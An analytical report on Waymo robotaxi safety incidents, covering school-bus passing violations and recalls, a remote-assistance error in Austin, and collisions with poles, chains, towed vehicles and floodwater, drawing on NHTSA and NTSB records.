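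Austin ISD took the five violations in November as proof that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The dates support the complaint about speed much better than the complaint about the fix itself. The district counted violations from Waymo's letter of 5 November, and the last came on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the new software, so each could have involved a car that did not yet have it. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (Korosec, 2025) wrongly places all five after 17 November, which would have been much stronger evidence that the fix had failed.

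The district still had good reason to feel misled. By its account, Waymo had assured it by letter that updates were in place, on the same day that Waymo began to install them.

Austin recorded 14 violations in the eleven weeks up to 5 November and five in the next nine days. The rate roughly tripled, when a working fix spreading through the fleet should have lowered it. The numbers are small, and the earlier average may be misleadingly low because the eleven weeks include a period before most cars had the faulty release. Austin's cars may also have been among the last to receive the update. A proper comparison requires the number of stopped school buses that the cars met in each period. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered one.

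The defect Waymo described does not seem to explain every violation. Waymo defined it as affecting cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus, and evidently counts slowing as enough, since the first known car only slowed to 5 mph. The definition fits the cars that paused and then steered around the bus well. Other cars passed one stop arm, halted beside the bus and then passed the second. The definition fits these only from the halt onwards, so something else, perhaps late detection of the bus's signals, must explain why they passed the first arm. The definition does not fit cars that never slowed, but FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* describes several recordings in which cars kept accelerating past buses as students got on and off.

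Waymo's public statements were consistent with more than one cause. The company told FOX 7 Austin that a software issue had "contributed to" the incidents, a weaker claim than saying it caused them. In the recall report, Waymo described its October analysis as a response to "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that its cars had sometimes passed school buses before the August release.

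There is less evidence from outside Austin, but it is consistent with this. Education Week (2026) reported in January 2026 that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. That period begins three months before the faulty release, but all nine violations could have happened after it. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it judged "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents" to be high, partly because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week.

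Most plausibly, the August release made an existing weakness worse, and recall 25E084 describes what made it worse. Later events also support this reading. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate in November 2026, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy.

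### The Atlanta bus

The event that first drew NHTSA's attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A local station, WXIA-TV, aired video of it, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency's summary on opening the investigation, gives the fullest account.

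The driverless car came out of a side street and approached the right side of a school bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The bus had also extended its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. The car stopped, then turned briefly right to avoid the bus's front corner, swung left across the front of the bus, and drove away past its entire left side. Students were getting off on the right, near the crossing control arm, as the car went by.

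Waymo's explanation was quite different from the one it later gave in the recall. The company said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was trying to leave, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. It added that the car had kept a safe distance from the children.

This explanation is believable for the moment when the car first stopped. School buses have red lights at the front and back and a stop arm on the left, so a car facing the right-hand side of the bus may well have been unable to see either. The explanation is less convincing for what came next, because the car crossed in front of the bus and then drove along the side with the stop arm, so the signals should have come into view while it was still passing. Other clues were also present from the start, including children stepping off the bus and a bar extended from its bumper, and a person who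 saw these could have guessed that the lights were flashing without seeing them.

Whether the two explanations fit together depends partly on whether they concern the same car. The first event in Waymo's recall chronology has the same date as the Atlanta event, but Waymo did not name the city. It wrote that the car "slowed to 5 mph", whereas NHTSA described the Atlanta car as having stopped. Waymo said its field monitoring found the event, while NHTSA learned of the Atlanta one from the media. These differences don't settle the question, since Waymo's monitoring could have flagged a car that a bystander also filmed.

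If they were the same car, Waymo has explained one event in two ways, first as a failure to detect the bus's signals and later as a false determination that the car was blocking the bus. Both could be true if the car stopped only because the bus was in its path, then left because it determined that it was in the bus's way. But in the recall, Waymo described the sequence as starting with the car yielding to the signals, which it could not do without detecting them.

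If they were different cars, the Atlanta event had a separate cause and the recall may not cover it. In either case, the fix probably offers little protection, because it requires the ADS to remain stopped for a school bus with active signals, which does not help if the ADS cannot determine whether the signals are active.

If the bus's signals were hidden, the car would also not have requested help, but for a different reason. Its software would have found no conflict because it lacked the information that made moving wrong. Waymo could have designed its cars to treat a stopped school bus with hidden lights as ambiguous and request help. Waymo's explanation mentions no such request from the Atlanta car, but that is fairly weak evidence that the car didn't make one.

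### A student still in the road

In one of Austin's recordings, from South First Street on 14 November, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and a student crossed in front of it. NewsNation reported that the car then accelerated before the student had crossed the other lane. According to Austin ISD, it continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles were stopped. Two days earlier, in north Austin, another Waymo car had passed a bus while students were crossing.

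Waymo told reporters that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". This is consistent with the video from South First Street, in which the student had left the car's path but was still in the road. However, the law requires drivers to wait while the bus is signaling them to stop, even if they are not about to hit anyone.

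Waymo's test has some value, because its cars do detect pedestrians and brake for them, which may be part of the reason none of these incidents ended in a collision. But a student who has just crossed one lane may drop something and turn back, or a friend may follow from behind the bus. In either case, an accelerating car would have to detect the child and stop in time, a risk that staying stopped avoids.

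The sequence fits the defect closely. At first, both the student in front of the car and the signals on the bus required it to stay where it was. Once the student had left the car's lane, only the signals did, and the defect allowed a false prediction to outweigh them. The last citation that Waymo linked to the defect also dates from 14 November. If that citation was for South First Street, the car was still running the old software nine days after Waymo had begun to replace it.

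## School-bus violations after the software fix, and the car that asked and got a wrong answer

Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix on 17 November 2025, so some of the November violations may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update. On 1 December, a Waymo car that had the update passed a school bus in Austin while students were boarding. According to a Reuters story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the school district said this showed that the programming changes "did not resolve the issue or our concerns".

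The district's November letter listed 19 violations. The district's count reached 20 by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News. Education Week reports 23 incidents before the NTSB decided on 23 January 2026 to investigate. The district therefore recorded four or five violations after its letter.

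Five violations in about nine weeks is a lower rate than the earlier average of 1.5 a week. But those weeks included the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, and the rate while buses were running was probably close to one a week. Waymo told an Austin television station in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. That may be true, but the update was supposed to keep the cars stationary, and violations continued.

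Koopman's critique, *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, counts three engineering failures: the original software, the November fix and the December recall. The count should be two, because the recall report filed with NHTSA only documented the November fix.

Koopman also compared Waymo with human drivers. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations for passing school buses, including 24 to Waymo, which had a local fleet of about 200 cars. That is 12 violations per 100 cars, compared with roughly one per 100 for everyone else. The comparison is too harsh on Waymo because a robotaxi may be on the road throughout both school runs, while most private cars are not. A fair comparison would count the stopped buses each group met, but nobody has published that number. It is harder for Waymo to answer the district police's finding that about 98 percent of drivers who received a violation in the first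 semester did not receive a second.

### Seven buses in a parking lot

In December Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, offered Waymo the use of a parking lot and some buses. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. District staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo's people requested.

Waymo described the work as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later told a Senate hearing much the same, adding that Waymo was evaluating each incident and had already made some further software fixes, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*.

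In the recall, Waymo blamed a feature that put getting out of a bus's way ahead of waiting for it. Footage of light patterns would do little to correct that, but it would help if the software sometimes failed to recognise that a bus's signals were on. The choice of data therefore suggests a perception fault, which Waymo did not mention in the recall report. Waymo has not said that it found one, but such a fault would also explain the cars that never slowed down.

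"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News. Engineers need time to turn new footage into tested software, so the later violations do not show that the session was useless. The stronger complaint is that Waymo kept its cars on the road at school times in the meantime, against the district's request.

### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

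The best-documented violation happened at about 7:55 on a clear, dry Monday morning. The NTSB reconstructed it in a preliminary account dated 3 March 2026 (investigation HWY26FH007).

A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic. It has no divider, so eastbound drivers had to stop too. An empty Waymo car approaching in the left eastbound through-lane was the first vehicle to stop.

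Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

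In most of the cases covered so far, the car probably never requested human help. Here the request is documented, and the car sent it at the right moment, while it was stopped and not yet a danger to the students. A correct answer would have kept it stopped, but the human gave a wrong one.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. If Waymo had agreed, this car would not have been on East Oltorf Street.

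### What the agent could have seen

The NTSB has not described what was on the agent's screen. Waymo's agents normally get live video from the car's exterior cameras and can rewind it. Conditions were good for a camera. The stop arms are on the driver's side of the bus, which was nearer the Waymo car, with the turn lane and one westbound lane between them.

The three westbound cars that drove between the Waymo car and the bus could still have misled the agent, since each may have hidden the stop arms for a moment. Strobing lights are also dark for part of every cycle, so an agent who only glanced at the video could have seen them while they were off. Neither explanation is very satisfying, because a stop arm stays out and the agent could have looked again.

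The traffic may have influenced the agent's answer more. By the time the agent replied, four drivers had passed the bus, in both directions. Drivers are supposed to stop when a school bus is signalling, so someone watching on a screen in Michigan could reasonably have concluded that this one wasn't. The NTSB has not said that this happened, but if it did, the agent relied on drivers who were breaking the law. The city issues thousands of tickets for this violation, so the Waymo car's stop was a better guide than the other drivers' behaviour.

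### A question with two parts and one answer

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was another kind of vehicle, or that it was a school bus with its lights off. An agent who could not see the signals might also have chosen "No" if the screen offered no better option. The NTSB has published the question and the answer but not the options the agent had.

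The wording of the question also limited what the agent could correct. It was a yes-or-no question about the bus, and the car then used the answer to determine how to drive. An agent who noticed students at the kerb but no flashing lights could not have reported the students in a yes-or-no answer. Waymo's agents have other tools, such as marking a lane as closed, but it is unknown whether this agent could have used one to hold the car.

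Narrow questions are useful because agents can answer them quickly, software can act on the answers without interpreting free text, and the human supplies a fact instead of making a driving decision from another state. But a wrong "no" to this question sends the car past a bus that is loading, which is much more serious than a wrong "yes" that keeps it waiting behind or opposite a bus that is not. Waymo could reduce wrong "no" answers by having agents confirm separately that the lights are off and the stop arms are folded before the car may go. This would take a few seconds longer, but it would force the agent to look for the two things that matter.

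Even so, the format cannot carry all the blame. The question was clear enough, and the correct answer was "yes".

### Should the car have overruled the agent?

Companies say their vehicles do not simply obey remote staff. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Aurora wrote that, under the industry guidance it follows, the driving system "exclusively determines how to safely execute the suggestion". Waymo also says its cars can refuse advice.

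This protection works best for a suggested path. If an agent proposes a route through cones, the car's sensors can show whether anything is in the way. The protection is weaker when the car asks a factual question because its own evidence is inconclusive. There would be little reason to ask if the car rejected every answer that conflicted with that evidence.

But the car could have treated the answer as evidence and weighed it against its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gave a 70 percent probability that the signals were active, and that agents answer this question wrongly 5 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

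(0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

An 11 percent chance of driving past a loading school bus is far too high. To reduce it to one in a thousand, agents would have to be wrong no more than about once in 2,300 answers. Even that rate would be enough only if the agents' mistakes were unrelated to the car's uncertainty, but a passing vehicle could block the view for both.

The NTSB has not released the real probabilities. The car's estimated probability that the signals were on may have been far below 70 percent, in which case a "No" would leave less doubt that they were off. But the calculation shows why a single human answer is weak grounds for moving when the car already has fair evidence that it should stay stopped.

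The car also had no need to decide quickly. A school bus usually finishes loading, folds in its stop arms and leaves, so the car could have waited and asked for help only if the bus stayed much longer than usual. A construction zone is different because a lane may stay closed all day, and a car that waits without asking could be stuck for that long. Before the NTSB published its account, Koopman had suggested the even simpler rule of treating every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its lights show. Robotaxis would then sometimes wait opposite a broken-down bus, which is a small drawback, though it could block a street.

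Once the car moved off, it presumably got a closer view of the bus, with the stop arms still out. The NTSB has not explained why the car did not then stop again.

The November fix probably did not help here, because it depends on the software treating the signals as active, and the agent had just told the car they were not. The car could have passed the bus even with the fix working as designed.

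### What the NTSB has not established

The NTSB labelled its account preliminary and is still working to determine the probable cause. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), published two days after the account, wrongly presents the cause as settled in its headline. The agent's answer was wrong, but investigators may yet decide that the video, the wording of the question, the agent's training or the car's handling of the answer mattered as much. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) also makes an error, saying the car stopped behind the bus when the car was coming from the opposite direction.

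The NTSB has not published how long the agent took to answer, how confident the software was when it sent the question, or whether the software could challenge the reply. It also has not said how many of the other Austin violations involved remote staff. It mentions one on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but does not say whether that car requested help. Without this information, we can't assume that every other car passed its bus without requesting help, or that the 12 January case was typical.

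Waymo's answers to NHTSA could settle some of this. Six weeks before the East Oltorf Street incident, NHTSA (2025) asked the company what criteria the ADS or remote assistance uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface. The answers were due on 20 January 2026, but there seems to be no public copy of them, nor any NTSB account more recent than the one from March.

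### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, almost three-quarters of the company's fleet according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and Claims Journal reports that the agency has yet to determine what caused the later incidents.

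Even if the fix halved the rate of incidents, most of them could still have come after it, because that period was much longer. The faulty release was on the road for about three months before Waymo finished replacing it. NHTSA then had almost a year, including about nine months of school, to collect further incidents.

NHTSA has kept its total count of incidents confidential, so the number after the fix is unclear. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a small site that quotes the agency's filing, notes that the public version lists eight citations from the Austin district but withholds the number of incidents that came from Waymo. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations before the fix was complete. If NHTSA counted all of those, it must know of at least 20 after the fix, many more than the district had reported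 by January. If it counted only some of them, the later number could be much smaller.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny quotes this from Waymo's statement to Reuters and TechCrunch, and St-Pierre reports the same claim, drawing on Reuters. The claim therefore rests on Waymo's word, but it is specific, and the Austin district could easily contradict it if it were false.

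The claim carries more weight for Austin than for anywhere else because all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. Several months of school without a citation would be good evidence that the cars there have improved, provided they still drive at school times. But Waymo's wording suggests that citations continued until about March, some four months after the November fix was complete. If the incidents NHTSA counted also stopped then, more of them happened in those four months or so than in the three months before the fix, and the monthly rate fell by about a quarter at most. Any improvement since then probably came from a later change, perhaps one of the further fixes that Peña mentioned to the Senate.

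Some incidents also produce no citation. NHTSA asked Waymo about any car that passed a bus while the stop arm was only beginning to extend, which a school district might not ticket. Where buses have no cameras, a car can pass one without anyone issuing a citation.

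## Collisions with poles, chains, gates and a towed truck

A Waymo car that drives into a pole leaves damage and a crash report, whereas the only record of one passing a school bus may be footage from the bus's cameras. Waymo recalled its software twice over collisions with stationary objects before the school-bus recall. In at least one of those collisions, the software had detected the object, but the car hit it anyway.

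At 11:47 a.m. on 21 May 2024, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley at 8 mph. These details come from Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, which the tracking site Platform Aeronaut copied as *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-7794* (2024). Nobody was hurt, but the car needed a tow. Wessling (2024) reported in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* that poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road rather than on a kerb. The car was on its way to collect a passenger and hit the pole as it pulled over.

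### Four conditions for hitting a pole

In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company said that a collision could occur if all of the following were true:

1. The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave the object a low "damage score".
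3. The object was in the car's intended path, as it might be during a pullover.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

On most streets, a wrong damage score for a pole would do no harm. Poles usually stand behind a kerb, which the map can record as a hard edge, and a robotaxi would steer around a pole if a car were parked beside it. The alley had neither protection, so the low score led to the crash. This may be why the flaw lasted so long. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, more than two years before the crash.

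Pulling over was also a factor. In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Koopman guessed that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that testing had not covered pulling over with a pole in the area where the car meant to stop. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was also pulling over.

Waymo updated the software and the map in all 672 affected vehicles within 16 days. The map updates added a hard edge between poles and the drivable surface to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications", which implies that the map of the alley had fallen short of the company's own standard. Koopman, however, wrote that there was no mapping error, because the whole surface of the alley was drivable except where a pole stood. He is right that the map described the ground fairly, and that adding an edge is only a workaround for a bad score. The workaround is still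 useful, because a mapped edge should keep the car away from a pole even if the software scores the pole wrongly again, but it doesn't help with a pole that is missing from the map.

Waymo's cars still occasionally hit poles. A June 2026 crash report describes one in Phoenix that reversed into a pole at 1 mph while parking, though the collision may have been unrelated to damage scores.

### What a damage score does

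Waymo did not define the damage score in its recall report. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with an object would cause.

A robotaxi needs some estimate of this kind because it cannot brake for everything. *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Waymo patent application (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues, 2018), noted that driverless cars often stopped abruptly or swerved for things they could have driven over. It proposed software that classes each object as drivable or not drivable by comparing a confidence value with a threshold, and lets the car drive over anything classed as drivable. The software can learn from examples of what other vehicles drove over.

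There is no evidence that the car in Phoenix used this method. In one version of the proposal, the software removes tall objects before sorting begins, because a car should not drive over anything close to bumper height. With that filter, a utility pole would not have received a score.

Low objects are harder for a robotaxi to judge than utility poles, which are clearly obstacles. According to a February 2024 crash report, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a white object less than 12 inches high at 26 mph and was damaged. An object like that could be a plastic bag or a lump of concrete, and a car approaching at night has little time to tell which.

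Published research shows how a score of this kind can influence a car's path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defines the risk of a collision as its probability multiplied by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. *RACP* (2024) uses a similar scale for severity, where 0 means no harm. In *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), the planning software calculates a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, traffic rules and other factors for every candidate path, and uses the totals to choose the best one.

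Waymo has not said how its own planning software uses the damage score, so the following example is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that the software compares three ways of pulling over in the alley, and calculates the cost of each as

100 × (probability of hitting the pole × damage score) + other costs

where the other costs cover discomfort, delay and stopping in an awkward place.

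| Path | Probability of hitting the pole | Other costs | Total cost if the damage score is 0.01 | Total cost if the damage score is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over directly, into the pole | 0.99 | 1 | 2.0 | 90.1 |
| Steer around the pole and stop beyond it | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stop in the middle of the alley | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the low damage score, driving into the pole carries half the penalty of the next-best path. The car would take that path at any score below about 0.03. If a rubbish bin with a damage score of 0.3 stood in front of the pole, the penalty for the direct path would rise by about 30 and the car would steer around both. This is how the fourth condition in the recall report could work.

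In this example, the software correctly detects and locates the pole and predicts a collision with 99 percent probability. A trigger tied to low confidence would not fire, because the software has high confidence in all its estimates. The only error is in the damage score, which the calculation uses without checking.

Koopman thinks something close to this happened, with the software correctly classifying the object as a utility pole but a setting marking all utility poles as acceptable to hit. He labels the setting as speculation and calls it the simplest of several possibilities. The recall report only partly supports him. Waymo listed the low score as a separate condition, which would be largely redundant if every pole received one, and did not say that the software had identified the object as a pole. The software may have scored each object individually and given this one too low a score.

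Another possibility is that the score correctly measured the wrong thing. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm* counts only harm to people, so an empty car that hits a pole at 8 mph would score close to zero. If Waymo's score worked similarly, the software could have scored the collision correctly and still chosen a path that no sensible driver would take.

One alternative is to penalize every contact heavily, whatever the object. The planner in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning* does roughly this, since its penalty for overlap is the same for any obstacle in the path. Such a planner would have avoided the pole, but it would avoid a drifting plastic bag just as firmly if the perception software passed it on as an obstacle. Needless braking can hurt people too. NHTSA closed an evaluation of the robotaxi company Zoox with a recall over sudden, unexpected braking. Vehicles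 had run into Zoox's from behind in four crashes, three of which caused injuries. Waymo's pole and barrier recalls involved no injuries.

### Sixteen collisions with chains and gates

The pole recall followed one crash. A year later, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had found seven of the collisions, which took place between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the agency about the other nine, the last in December 2024.

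Most of the collisions with a published description were minor. A November 2023 report from Tempe, Arizona, describes a car that touched a hanging chain in a parking lot at 2 mph. An April 2024 report from Santa Monica describes a similar contact at 4 mph, as the car turned into a parking lot late in the evening.

Waymo attributed the 16 collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the ADS responded to the detection. It did not elaborate on either cause or say how many of the collisions were due to each.

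A chain across an entrance is thin, sags and leaves most of the gap empty, so the car's software might detect it late, in fragments or as something else. The planning stage would then treat the entrance as open, and the car would have no reason to request help, as when a school bus's signals are hidden from view.

An error of response means that the ADS detected the barrier well enough but did not stop for it. It might have given the chain a low damage score, or predicted that a gate would open in time. These are guesses, but in any such case the software already had the information needed to request help, so better sensors would not fix the error.

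A car that hits a chain across an entrance has missed an instruction to keep out as well as an obstacle. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA counted chains and gates that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, alongside signs and signals. It asked how Waymo handles devices that someone moves after the company has mapped an area. That question makes sense for parking lots, where staff may hang a chain at closing time and take it down in the morning.

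Waymo wrote that when NHTSA began its evaluation in May 2024, it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was working on updates. The release that Waymo counts as the remedy came out on 7 November 2024 and reached the whole fleet by 26 December, two years after the first collision on NHTSA's list. That is much longer than the 16 days for the pole, but Waymo could add the pole to a map because it stays in place, whereas many chains are put up and taken down. The collisions also happened at low speed and had injured no one, which may have made them seem less urgent.

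### Barriers struck after the fix

Waymo claimed only that the November release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting a barrier, and the collisions continued. Platform Aeronaut's copies of Waymo's crash reports for 2025 include six in which a Waymo car drove into a chain in or at the entrance to a parking lot, at between 2 and 8 mph. The reports are from Tempe and Phoenix in April, Tempe in May, Los Angeles in June (two reports) and Austin in September. Three of the collisions happened between midnight and 4 a.m. and the other three in the morning, so darkness cannot fully explain them.

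In the seventh case, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-11467* (2025), a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot entrance in July 2025, then moved forward at 2 mph and hit the arm. The software had evidently detected the arm, since the car stopped for it, so the later error was probably in how the car responded. A car stuck at a barrier might well request help because it is not making progress, and a remote agent could have told it to go ahead, as happened in the case of the school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. Waymo's report does not mention remote staff, but that does not show that the car asked for no help.

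Seven collisions in six months is a higher monthly rate than 16 in two years. But Waymo's fleet grew from 444 driverless cars at the end of 2023 to 3,067 by December 2025, so the rate per car may have fallen. The later count is also less complete. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers, pointed out that NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds on 16 June 2025, and a car that brushes a chain may no longer appear in the data. These numbers cannot confirm or refute Waymo's claim that it significantly reduced such collisions, but they do show that the collisions continued.

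### How NHTSA's evaluation ended

NHTSA opened its evaluation of Waymo on 13 May 2024 with 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. In some incidents, cars hit gates, chains or parked vehicles. In others, they drove on the wrong side of the road or into construction zones. Ten days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) listed 31 incidents, including the utility pole crash from two days earlier. The agency wrote that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

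The remark is fair and clearly applies to the utility pole, but it uses a human standard and does not establish what the software had detected. An object that is obvious to a driver can be hard for a lidar sensor to detect, and vice versa.

NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions that led to each incident and to supply video of any involvement by remote assistance. In June it also asked whether each car had detected its own collision and how Waymo had first learned of it. The June questions matter for slow crashes because a car that did not register a 2 mph brush with a chain would not even send the automatic crash notice. For these collisions too, the absence of a help request is only inferred.

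The evaluation closed on 25 July 2025 (Asianet Newsable, 2025). Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* reports that NHTSA took no further action after 14 months, citing two recalls and its analysis of the available data. By then the agency had collected 367 reports, including 109 of crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

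The two recall reports describe a total of 17 collisions, one with a pole and 16 with barriers, so most of the 109 crashes have no published cause. At least five chain collisions happened after the November release but before NHTSA closed its investigation, so the closure is weak evidence that the problem had ended. More likely, the agency judged that the remaining danger did not justify further action. The 109 crashes caused only one injury, which gives that view some support.

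NHTSA also evaluated low-speed impacts by Teslas using Actually Smart Summon, a feature that brings a parked car to its owner. It closed the evaluation in April 2026 (NHTSA, *Closing Resume*, 2026). Because the feature is for privately owned cars, the evaluation is a poor guide to driverless taxis with remote staff.

### Wrong predictions: a towed pickup and an articulated bus

Poles and chains are stationary, so an ADS does not have to predict their movement. In two earlier recalls, by contrast, the software had detected a moving vehicle but predicted its movement wrongly.

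On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove straight along the shared center turn lane, while the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) confirms both collisions and states that the cars were moving only slightly faster than the tow truck. Neither car carried riders, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024).

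According to Waymo, the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned to one side, so it travelled at a persistent slant instead of following in the tow truck's tracks, and the software predicted its motion incorrectly. Vehicles usually go the way they point, and a towed vehicle usually follows the one in front, but this pickup did neither. Waymo did not say what the software predicted. If it predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck, for example, the lane ahead would have seemed about to clear.

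The pickup also kept its odd angle for minutes. As each Waymo car approached, the software probably made the same wrong prediction repeatedly. Comparing its previous prediction with what the pickup then did might have exposed the error before contact, but Waymo did not mention any such check.

Waymo called the chance of meeting such a combination exceptionally low. It had already replaced the software when it issued the recall, which covered 444 vehicles. The second collision makes the rarity less reassuring, because a vehicle that is rare in a city may still be on the road long enough to meet several cars with the same software.

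Nine months earlier, on 23 March 2023, a Cruise car had run into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a hinge, in San Francisco. Cruise gave a fuller explanation than Waymo did. The software perceived both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car, but once the bus was in the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would move with it. The software braked the car too late to avoid the bus.

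The rear section of the bus was directly ahead of the car and slowing, but the software gave more weight to its estimate of the front section, which it could not see. An attentive driver would brake because the back of the bus was getting closer, and might not know that the bus had a front section.

Cruise traced the flaw to a software release from 12 January 2023. The company installed new software on all its vehicles two days after the collision and then filed a recall covering 300 driving systems.

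### What the software had detected before impact

The published explanations vary in detail, but in most of these cases the software had data on the object before the car reached it.

| Collision | Had the software detected the object? | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|
| Utility pole, May 2024 | Yes, since it gave the object a damage score | The damage score |
| Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | In some cases | Detection in some cases, response in others |
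| Barrier arm, July 2025 | Apparently, since the car stopped for it | Not published |
| Towed pickup, December 2023 | Yes, since it predicted the pickup's motion | Prediction |
| Articulated bus, March 2023 | Yes, both sections at first and the rear one later | Prediction |

None of the recall reports describes a stage of the software that marked its own output as doubtful. The companies may have left out such a stage, but it probably would not have helped because of how planning works. Planning ranks the available paths using the scores and forecasts it receives, so it always puts one path first. It cannot distinguish a path that ranks first only because a score is far too low from one whose score is low because the path is safe.

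In most of these collisions, the car had enough time to ask for help. At 2 mph a car covers only about nine feet in the three seconds that a remote agent might take to reply, and even at 8 mph it can stop almost at once. The cars that rolled into chains, and the one that pulled over into a utility pole, could have stopped short and waited for an answer. An agent would probably have recognised the utility pole in the camera image within a moment.

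## Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that was "potentially untraversable", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and slowed down, but still drove in. In its recalls over poles and chains, Waymo did not describe any such uncertainty in the software.

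The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The radio station WMMO reported that the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain that day.

### Detecting water and stopping for it

Waymo defined the defect as a wrong response to something the car had detected. On "higher speed roadways", its cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. Muddy water hides its depth, so even with better detection, a car will often be unable to determine whether it can get through, and its software needs a safe response for those cases.

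Slowing down helps a car keep its grip on the road in shallow water, but a deep current can carry away even a car that enters slowly. If the water is impassable, slowing helps only if the car then stops.

Waymo did not explain why the defect was limited to faster roads. A spokesperson told The Next Web only that the problem was "specific to higher-speed roadways" (*Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026), which suggests that the cars already stopped for such water on slower streets. Perhaps the software gave more weight on fast roads to the risk that a stopped car would be hit from behind. That risk is real, but it justifies stopping gradually or turning off the road rather than entering a flood.

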